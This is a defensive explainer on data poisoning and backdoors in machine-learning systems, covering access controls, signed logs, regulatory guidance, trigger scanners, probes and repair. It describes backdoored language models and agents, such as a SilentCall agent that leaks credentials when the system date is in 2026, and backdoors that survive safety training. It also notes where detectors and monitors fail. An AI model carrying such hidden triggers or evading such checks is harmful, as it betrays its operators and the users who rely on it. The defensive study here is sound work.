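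Limiting how much data each source can contribute means an attacker has to control more sources. If a developer accepts at most ten documents from any website, an attacker who wants 250 in the corpus needs 25 websites. This helps only if new sources are hard to get. An attacker who posts comments on other people's pages could spread them over hundreds of websites, so the limit would have to apply to each commenter, and a crawler usually can't identify commenters.

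A developer could also combine source limits with partition and vote by putting everything from one source into the same part. A lead of 35 to 15 would then hold against nine hostile sources, however many documents each one contributed. This requires reliable records of each document's source, because an attacker who could fake the source could spread poison over many parts.

A developer can compare new data with a small trusted reference set, which people have checked carefully. The bank could train its model with and without a new batch of payments and see whether the batch causes more errors on the trusted payments. At the fraud rate in the Handbook's simulated week, 1,000 randomly chosen payments would include only about nine frauds, so the bank should add more frauds to the set. Even then, the comparison would probably miss an attack on a single shop, because the set might contain no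 payments made at that shop.

Many defences that examine a finished model also need a small clean set, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). But trusted data isn't enough if a filter measures the wrong thing. Draganov and colleagues gave their word-frequency filter a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and it still flagged at most 5.4% of the poison.

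In double labelling, two people label the same example without seeing each other's answer, and a third decides if they disagree. If each independently makes a mistake in 2% of cases, both will give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in only 0.04%. The method also makes bribery harder. If one labeller in 20 works for the attacker and the bank pairs people at random, only about one pair in 400 will have two dishonest members. Clean-label poison still gets through, since two honest reviewers will agree on its label.

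Labelling everything twice doubles the work, so a bank might recheck a random tenth of its payments. If someone has flipped 50 labels, the chance the sample includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or about 99.5%. With five flipped labels, it is only 41%. A single wrong label will look like an honest mistake, so the bank should also track whose labels turn out to be wrong and whether the errors favour particular shops or customers. The recheck has to use the table the model will learn from, because an insider could change labels after both reviewers have finished.

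## Protection at the access level: who may change the data, and how changes are traced

An insider who changes labels after two reviewers have finished needs permission to write to the table. A bank that can't reliably tell false labels from true ones can still decide who may enter or change them, and keep a record of every change. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could poison the data, though it doesn't make the data true. If a false label is discovered later, the record shows whose account entered it.

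NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025) describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against. The first measure it suggests is ordinary access control.

### Write permissions and separate duties

A *write permission* lets an account add, change or delete certain records. At the bank, the card terminals' software should be able to add payments but not labels. Investigators should be able to label only their own alerts. The training program only needs to read the data. Nobody should have to edit the finished table by hand.

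Narrow permissions limit the damage that a dishonest employee can do. Suppose a shop had 24 frauds last month and the bank distributes alerts at random among 12 investigators. An investigator who can edit the whole table can relabel all 24 frauds, while one who can label only their own alerts can relabel about two. The random distribution matters because a dishonest investigator who could choose alerts would choose that shop's.

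Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, labels, the model, the source code and the test data as separate capabilities that an attacker may have. Most of these correspond to permissions that a bank can give to different people. Source code is easy to overlook, but someone who can edit the data-cleaning program can change every row without permission to write to the table, so changes to that program need approval too. "Test data" here includes the inputs that the finished model receives in use, and the bank can't remove control over those inputs from an attacker who has a card.

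*Separation of duties* means that different people collect, label and approve the data. An investigator can't approve the table, and the approver can't edit labels, so someone can poison the data undetected only if two people are dishonest or the approver is careless.

Carelessness is the more likely problem, since nobody can read 67,240 payments a week. The approver should get a list of the labels that have changed since they were first entered. Many changes from "genuine" to "fraud" will be innocent, because customers complain late. Changes from "fraud" to "genuine" are probably rarer and are the ones a fraudster wants, so the bank could require a written reason for each.

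A team of three can't separate every duty, but it can have a second person approve each version of the data. Database administrators are harder to restrict because they can usually bypass the permissions they manage.

### Logs and snapshots

An *append-only log* accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. If an investigator corrects a label, the log keeps the old label, the new one, the time and the investigator's name. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in four countries, recommends such a log with cryptographic protection, so that no single party can alter data undetected.

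One common way to protect a log is to chain its entries together. The hash stored with entry $e_i$ also depends on the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

If an administrator alters entry 40 of 1,000, the stored hashes from entry 40 onwards no longer match the log. The administrator could recalculate them all, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to somebody the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. The final hash of the rewritten log would then differ from the auditor's copy.

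A log can also reveal deleted records. If someone deletes all the records of confirmed fraud at one terminal, the log still contains the entries from when those records were created.

A *snapshot* is a fixed, numbered copy of the whole dataset. Applying the logged changes to last week's snapshot should produce this week's. If it doesn't, somebody has changed the dataset without logging it. The model registry that *ChequeMark* proposes could link each model to its data by including the number and hash of the snapshot it was trained on.

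NSA's guidance recommends append-only storage where feasible but allows for cases where an organisation may need to delete old material. The bank could then log the deletion, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it.

### What hashes and digital signatures prove

Let $D$ be the table the bank approved, $D'$ the file the training program is about to read, and $H$ a hash function. If $H(D') = H(D)$, the two files are almost certainly identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash for the functions in current use.

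A hash involves no secret, so anyone can calculate one for a poisoned file. A digital signature adds the approver's secret key $sk$ and the matching public key $pk$:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(D)), \qquad \text{Verify}(pk, H(D'), \sigma) = \text{valid or invalid}.$$

| Successful check | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches one stored beside the file | Accidental damage is very unlikely | Somebody may have replaced both the file and the hash |
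| The hash matches one stored where the file's editors can't write | The file is the same as when somebody recorded the hash | Whether the data was true at that time |
| The digital signature is valid | Somebody with the secret key approved exactly this file | Whether they checked it, were honest, or had stolen the key |
| The digital signature is valid and also covers the expected version number | The same, and the file is the version the bank meant to use | The same |

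The version number matters because an old digital signature stays valid. Suppose the bank finds 50 false labels in its February table and signs a corrected version in March. If an insider puts the February file back, its signature will still pass the check. The training program therefore also has to check that the file's version number matches the version it should be reading.

The NSA recommends that the person who makes each revision also digitally sign it, so that the record shows who made which change. This works only if employees have their own keys, because a signature made with a key shared by a whole team identifies only the team.

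### One table from payment to training

The stages below follow the bank's table, which includes a 250-euro purchase made with a stolen card. The approver digitally signs the table, and the training program checks the signature before training starts.

| Stage | Possible attack | Does the bank catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fraudster makes harmless purchases at a shop so that the model will learn to trust it | No, because the payments really took place |
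| Labelling | An investigator marks the 250-euro purchase as genuine | No, but the log shows who did it |
| Cleaning | Somebody alters the cleaning program so that it changes the label | Only if the approver compares the labels before and after cleaning |
| Approval | A dishonest approver signs a table with false labels | No, because the digital signature is valid |
| Storage | An administrator changes the label in the approved table | Yes, because the hash changes |
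| Copying | An intruder alters the copy on its way to the training machine | Yes, if the program checks the copy it will read |
| Training | Malicious code changes the data in memory after the check | No |

Changes to the file after approval are therefore easy to catch, but any data that was already false at approval is protected along with the rest. The bank can narrow this gap by having investigators sign each verdict as they enter it. Any later change to a label would then be detectable, even before the whole table is approved. Signing would not prevent an investigator from entering a false verdict.

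The last check should come just before training. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate whenever a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database for changes.

### Hashes for lists of web addresses

If a picture dataset is only a list of web addresses, someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the pictures stored there. The maintainer can protect the dataset by downloading every picture once and publishing its hash beside the address. Developers who download the pictures later recalculate the hashes and discard any picture that doesn't match.

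*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), in which Carlini and colleagues described the attack, proposes a defence of this kind. The defence assumes that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the list. If a picture was already poisoned when the maintainer calculated its hash, the poisoned version will pass the check.

The check also discards pictures that have changed for innocent reasons. A website may compress its pictures, shrink them for phones or add a logo. Each of these changes the bytes and therefore the hash, even if people would hardly notice a difference. On a text page, a new advertisement or date also changes the hash.

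If 1% of the listed pictures changed each month, about 79% would still match after two years ($0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$), so developers would lose about a fifth of the dataset. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep more pictures, but it would also make it easier for attackers to use clean-label poisoning, which often relies on small changes. The NSA instead recommends that maintainers periodically download the material again, check what has changed, and remove or flag it.

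Wikipedia needs a different defence because its pages are supposed to change. The software that copies the English Wikipedia works through the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. About 32% of reversals of bad edits took more than an hour, so a well-timed false edit had a fair chance of being copied.

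Copying the articles in random order would force an attacker to keep a false edit in place for much longer. Wikipedia could also delay publishing the copy until volunteers have reviewed recent edits. The NSA recommends both measures but notes that they depend on reviewers noticing the edit, so a subtle one could still end up in the copy.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

NSA (2025) announced *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025, guidance it wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Its ten general recommendations differ a good deal in how much they help against poisoning.

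| What the measures mainly stop | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Data from unreliable or unknown sources | Use reliable sources and track provenance |
| Unnoticed changes to data | Check hashes; have people digitally sign data and revisions |
| Changes by people or programs without permission | Use trusted computing infrastructure; classify data and control access |
| Theft or exposure of data | Encrypt data; use certified storage; apply privacy techniques; delete data securely |
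| Gaps in the other measures | Reassess the risks regularly |

Four of the ten mainly keep data secret, which does little to stop an insider from relabelling payments. However, encrypted connections also make it harder to alter data in transit, and *differential privacy*, one of the privacy techniques, limits how much any single record can affect a model. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a possible defence against targeted poisoning but warn that it may lower accuracy.

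None of the ten recommendations mentions separating duties. The guidance does refer readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls for further measures.

NSA's advice on telling drift from poisoning is less reliable. It suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But a backdoor may not change measured performance at all, and an attack that imitates gradual changes in sensor readings would look like drift. A bank therefore shouldn't assume its data is sound because performance is declining slowly.

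The guidance also recommends adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poisoned data. The gibberish study, which came out later that year, found that this offers little protection against a simple backdoor.

### Later guidance and technical standards

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first issued its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, and NCSC New Zealand also publishes it. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), seven agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States worked on the March 2026 revision. MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) identifies quarantining and testing data before full adoption as key additions.

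The Australian guidance focuses more on suppliers than the American-led guidance does. Organisations should identify their suppliers' subcontractors, review their security practices, and make sure they report incidents. Contracts can include the right to audit a supplier. The guidance also recommends an *AI bill of materials*, a list of a system's components, which for a model can include its training data sources.

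The guidance lists NIST's taxonomy codes for attacks on data and models, such as NISTAML.012 for clean-label poisoning and NISTAML.024 for targeted poisoning. Vassilev said in a presentation that the taxonomy's 2025 edition introduced this index so that people could refer precisely to individual attacks and mitigations. If a supplier claims to protect its data against "poisoning", a customer can ask which codes the claim covers.

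In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also recommend cleaning a dataset before protecting its provenance and integrity, because protecting it earlier would preserve any poisoned data.

Many of the technical standards the NSA cites deal with encryption, storage hardware and secure file deletion. The agency also recommends digital signatures that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. A bank could follow all of these standards and still train an AI system on false labels.

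*Content credentials* come closer to recording where data came from. They are cryptographically protected records, attached to a picture or other file, of who made it and how it has been edited. The NSA warns in its guidance that these records alone don't show whether the content is true.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest technical duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. Article 15(5), as published in the European Commission's *Article 15*, explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pretrained components.

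The same paragraph requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter them. That sentence may not cover the bank's insider, since an employee with a valid password is hardly an unauthorised third party. But the sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker is and could reasonably include insiders, so a provider that defended only against outsiders would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

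The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, which covers data quality, requires providers to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data. Training, validation and test data must be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The article doesn't mention attackers, but a provider that keeps good records of origin and labelling for Article 10 will also have much of the provenance information it needs to investigate poisoning.

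In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties:

| Type of high-risk system | Articles 10 and 15 apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III systems. If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the rules generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

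The bank's fraud model probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The category probably does cover the bank's loan-approval system.

The regulation also links Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets certain conditions in it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The European Union says that complying with the AI Act has been harder than expected, partly because technical standards are late. Until those standards are ready, providers must work out for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

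### Data an organisation owns, buys or scrapes

Controlling who can write to a dataset does little to protect data scraped from the open web, where anyone can publish a page. But most organisations also use data that they own or buy, and they have more control over that data.

**Data the organisation owns**, such as the bank's payment table, can have all the protections described so far. Outsiders still write to it through normal use, as a fraudster does by making a payment. The bank can't prevent that, but it can deny customer accounts permission to change labels or other customers' records.

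**Data the organisation buys** comes from people whose permissions the supplier manages, so the organisation has to rely on the contract. The bank could require labelling contractors to give every worker a separate account, include the change log with each delivery, and name any subcontractors. It could use its audit rights to check that these accounts and logs exist. The supplier should digitally sign each delivery, though a signature proves only that the data is what the supplier sent. The bank can then quarantine the delivery until it passes the bank's tests.

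For pretrained models, the NSA recommends asking developers to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate is useful, but it can't cover poisoned data that nobody has found. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises choosing models whose documentation lists their data sources and known limitations.

**Data the organisation scrapes** has no list of authorised writers, and an ordinary web crawl has no earlier trusted version to compare hashes with. However, if the organisation records each page's address, download time and hash on download, it can detect later tampering with its own copy and find everything that came from a suspicious website.

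NSA also suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but this is a weaker obstacle where strangers can post comments. In the HALFLIFE estimate, a comment on a page with a comment section had about a 4% chance of reaching the corpus, so an attacker would need only about 130 comments to get the same claim in from five websites. Requiring agreement would also discard true information that appears in only one place.

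The NSA advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data thoroughly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A bank that follows this advice may still depend on such data indirectly if it fine-tunes a language model, because the model's developer almost certainly trained it on a web crawl.

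## Protection at the application level: testing, limiting and repairing a system that may be poisoned

Data checks and access controls do not stop all poisoned data, so a bank also has to plan for a model that has already learned from some of it.

### Release tests that look in the right places

An ordinary accuracy test can reveal a backdoor only if a test case happens to contain the trigger, which is why the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored as well as clean ones.

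Targeted poisoning changes the average only slightly. Suppose a test set contains 385 frauds, four of them at one shop, and an unpoisoned model catches 300, including three at that shop. A poisoned model that misses all four catches 297, so the detection rate falls from 77.9% to 77.1%. Ordinary retraining could easily cause a change that small. If the bank counts by shop instead, it sees detection at that shop fall from three out of four to none.

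Such small groups also produce false alarms. A sound model that misses 22% of frauds will miss all four at a given shop with a probability of $0.22^4 \approx 0.0023$. If the bank tests 1,000 shops this way, it should expect about two to look suspicious without any attack, which is few enough for investigators to check easily.

The bank can also construct test cases instead of waiting for real ones. It could copy 100 confirmed frauds for each shop in its records, changing only the shop. If the model catches about 78 of the copies at most shops but only five at one, the bank should investigate. The reason may be innocent, such as that shop's long history without fraud. The test also detects only rules about shops, so it would miss a trigger based on the payment amount.

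The bank can compare a new model with the previous version without guessing where the poison is. It runs both on the same week of payments and examines the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of 67,240 payments, staff have about 336 cases to sort by shop and by investigator. The comparison can reveal only poison that arrived since the previous version, because two models with the same backdoor will agree.

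*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored language models with versions fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four standard benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. But scores on one of them, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. They fell when the backdoor switched off refusals and rose when it made the model's tone negative. A developer who can train a clean version for comparison could treat such a shift as a warning sign, but someone who has only downloaded the model usually can't make that comparison. Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data might also change the score.

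### Searching a finished model for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models, which looks for likely triggers in the text a model has memorised. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it generate text under 510 settings. It collects the strings that recur in this text and ranks them by their effect on the model's answers to a few simple questions. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers drastically.

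The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about once in 18 attempts.

When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the collected strings or did not rank in the top ten. In one successful case, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code, which is enough reason to reject a model.

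Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim. This is only partly true of the last step, because they recognised the insecure-code backdoors with a program that looks for known weaknesses in code. A backdoor that gave subtly wrong medical advice would need a different test.

The method also depends on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. The texts were short and all generated with the same settings, so this wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, but it suggests that models with such backdoors reproduce little text that the scanner could use.

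Hughes and colleagues assumed that a defender knows which unwanted behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test detection methods. The most successful was a simple method that inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed.

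The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real search would probably do worse, because the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Longer triggers also make the search much harder, since 24,000 tokens can form 576 million ordered pairs.

Some models misbehaved after almost any token. One safety classifier labelled harmful requests "safe" after 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false candidates by measuring how each token changed the model's internal processing of the request. They also regard a model as suspicious if it misbehaves this easily. A bank could reasonably reject such a model without determining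 whether it had been attacked.

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, held competitions in which teams tried to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which is fast but works best on smaller models. The other is to work backwards to an input that triggers the backdoor, which takes more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

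In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated the two groups perfectly, but every trigger in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely and some were much worse. An attacker who needs only one success among many users might accept an unreliable backdoor.

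BAIT, which won both language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger. It starts a reply with each possible token and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on three families of their own backdoored models, it detected between 43% and 92% of the models, depending on the family. On a fourth family, it failed to finish within 24 hours. A detector's score on one collection of models is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another.

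Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models, despite the perfect scores. The competition used fixed phrases as triggers, whereas an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### Limiting what an output can cause

Since any of these searches can miss a backdoor, the application around the model should limit the damage. Suppose a company runs a coding agent with a backdoor that makes it download and run an attacker's script. Under the principle of *least privilege*, the agent's account can read and change only the files it needs for its task. The script runs under the same restrictions, so it can't open the payroll files.

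*Isolation* means running the agent on a separate or virtual machine that can't reach the company's other systems. If that machine can contact only a short list of internet addresses, the download fails because the attacker's server isn't on the list.

The company can also put a program between the model and its tools that carries out only actions on an approved list, such as running the project's tests. The entries need to be narrow, because permission to run any Python program, for instance, would allow almost everything the list is meant to prevent.

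A person should confirm any action that is expensive or hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting a database, before the system takes it. They need to see the exact command or account number, since a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly. Confirmation requests should be rare, because someone who approves 200 a day will soon stop reading them.

Reading an agent's answers is not enough to detect poisoning. The attack in *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent out secret credentials. The finished agent gave users the same answer whatever the date, but when the system date was in 2026 it also leaked the credentials. The defences in *SilentCall* therefore inspect the tool calls.

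These limits don't require anyone to know the trigger, because they depend only on the actions the model attempts. A blocked address stays blocked whether the request comes from a backdoor, a prompt injection or a mistake. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limits, since a poisoned model may ignore a rule in its instructions.

Lists of permitted actions help much less when the harm is a plausible wrong answer. A fraud model can only pass or stop a payment, and both actions are permitted, so a list can't block it from passing a 250-euro purchase made with a stolen card. The bank can still cap the loss, for example by asking for extra confirmation after three such purchases in a day, so that the thief gets at most 750 euros before the check.

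Important decisions need a second source, which should not depend on the same data as the AI system. Before using a pressure limit from the company's AI assistant, a technician can compare it with the plate on the machine. Another model fine-tuned on the same manuals would probably repeat a false limit. Similarly, staff can call a supplier on a number they already had before paying into its new account.

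### Monitoring in use

To profit from a backdoor, an attacker has to get the trigger into the model's input, which gives monitoring a chance to catch it. One method is a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state while it processes a request. A developer records the average internal state on two contrasting groups of inputs, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and scores a new input $x$ with

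$$s(x) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0)\cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the model's internal state for that input. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from examples containing neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The probe still scored a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Matsuoka concludes from these results that finding a trigger and detecting the moment it takes effect are different problems.

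Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, and defenders don't have those prompts. This is a good reason not to rely on probes when testing a model before release, but it matters less when monitoring a model in use, because the attacker then supplies the trigger.

Probes work better on some backdoors than on others. Reese and colleagues report tests in which researchers knew the triggers and used them to build the probes. On the same measure, the best probe for each backdoor averaged 99.8% when the attacker's response had directly followed the trigger in training, but 86.5% when it had come at a random later point.

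A probe that scores high on this measure can also raise many false alarms. If it flags 1% of ordinary requests and the model receives a million of them a day, staff face 10,000 false alarms a day. The company could instead use the probe only to hold risky actions, such as contacting a new address, until someone has checked them.

To catch plausible wrong answers, the bank has to check outcomes. Its investigators normally see only the payments the model flags, so it should also phone a small random sample of customers whose payments passed. If the model lets through 20 frauds a week at one shop, a 1% sample has an 18% chance of including at least one in a week and an 87% chance over ten weeks. Complaints may reveal the pattern sooner, but only if customers notice the charges.

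### Repairing a poisoned system

If a company deletes a malicious file, the file can't run again, though staff may still have to replace stolen passwords and undo changes to the system. Deleting a poisoned record doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the model no longer reads the record.

In the example with eight payments, an attacker relabelled the fraud that scored 6 and so moved the classifier's boundary from 5 to 5.6. If the bank only deletes that record from the training data, the running classifier's boundary stays at 5.6, so it still passes a fraud that scores 5.5. Retraining without the record moves the boundary to 5.25. To get back to 5, the bank has to correct the label and retrain.

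**Rollback**, which means restoring an earlier version of the model, is usually the quickest repair. The bank needs a version trained before the first poisoned record arrived, so it has to know when the attack began. An older model will also miss newer kinds of fraud, so investigators may have to catch those with hand-written rules for a while. If somebody poisoned a language model's pretraining data, there may be no clean earlier version to restore.

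**Retraining from a trusted snapshot** is more thorough. It is practical for a small fraud model, but a language-model developer may have to repeat pretraining and everything after it. The partition-and-vote method reduces the work, because only classifiers trained on a poisoned part of the data need retraining. If 20 poisoned records are spread at random over 50 parts, about 17 of the 50 classifiers would need it.

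Deleting the records that the attacker changed may still leave false labels in the table. Suppose a bank's poisoned model passed fraudulent payments at one shop for three months. Investigators never saw those payments, so any fraud that the customer also overlooked is now labelled genuine. The attacker never touched these records, but a model retrained on them could learn to trust the shop again. Before retraining, the bank should recheck the payments that the poisoned model passed.

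**Removing learned behaviour** from a finished model would avoid the cost of retraining, but results so far are mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of standard safety training, and one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect. Matsuoka reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's internal state to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to show it.

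Finding the trigger first can help repair a poisoned model. One TrojAI team used triggers it had reconstructed from text models to reduce the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Even at 5.8%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

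Hughes and colleagues tried *pruning*, which means deleting parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on only a few of them. Deleting half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the tone negative were harder to remove. After 90% of the network was deleted, they succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, more often than before, although the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

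Repairing a poisoned model is difficult partly because it is hard to know what to delete. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. The researchers knew the triggers, but a defender may not.

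Rolling back or retraining a model that makes important decisions is therefore safer than trying to remove the behaviour, if the organisation still has an earlier model or sound data.

### The arithmetic of combined layers

Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one component among several defences. How much each extra layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the others. If $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ mean that the respective check misses an attack, the chance that all three miss it is

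$$P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\,P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2).$$

Suppose each of three checks misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three together miss $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, the second and third checks catch nothing that the first missed, and the combination still misses 10%.

Most real combinations probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of attacks get past every check of a certain kind, and the checks fail independently on the rest. Each check must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining attacks to reach 10% overall, and three checks together miss

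$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

That is about 50 times the figure for independent failures. The bank can't get the total below 5% by adding more similar checks. A different kind of check that caught half of that 5% would bring the total down to about 2.5%.

The *Phantom Transfer* experiments give a real example of shared failure. A filter for unusual words and a language-model judge each missed more than 94% of the same ordinary-looking poison, so using both would have added little. A defender should therefore choose layers that rest on different assumptions:

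| Layer | What it relies on | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter on the training data | Poison looks unusual | Poison that resembles ordinary records |
| Search for triggers | The trigger is a short, fixed phrase | A trigger based on a topic or context |
| Limits on actions | The harm requires a forbidden action | A plausible wrong answer |
| Phone calls to randomly chosen customers | The customer knows what happened | Frauds outside the sample |

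A coding agent would benefit most from limits on its actions combined with a search for triggers. For the fraud model, the bank would do better to spend its money on phone calls and on testing the model separately for each shop, because an insider who relabels payments can poison the model without a trigger or a forbidden action.

As with a single filter, an attacker who knows the checks can choose an attack they miss, so the real rate may be much higher than 10%.

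False alarms also add up across checks. If three independent checks each stop 1% of sound models, together they stop about 3%. When the checks screen payments or user requests, 3% can mean thousands of cases a day, and staff who can't keep up may start approving them unread.
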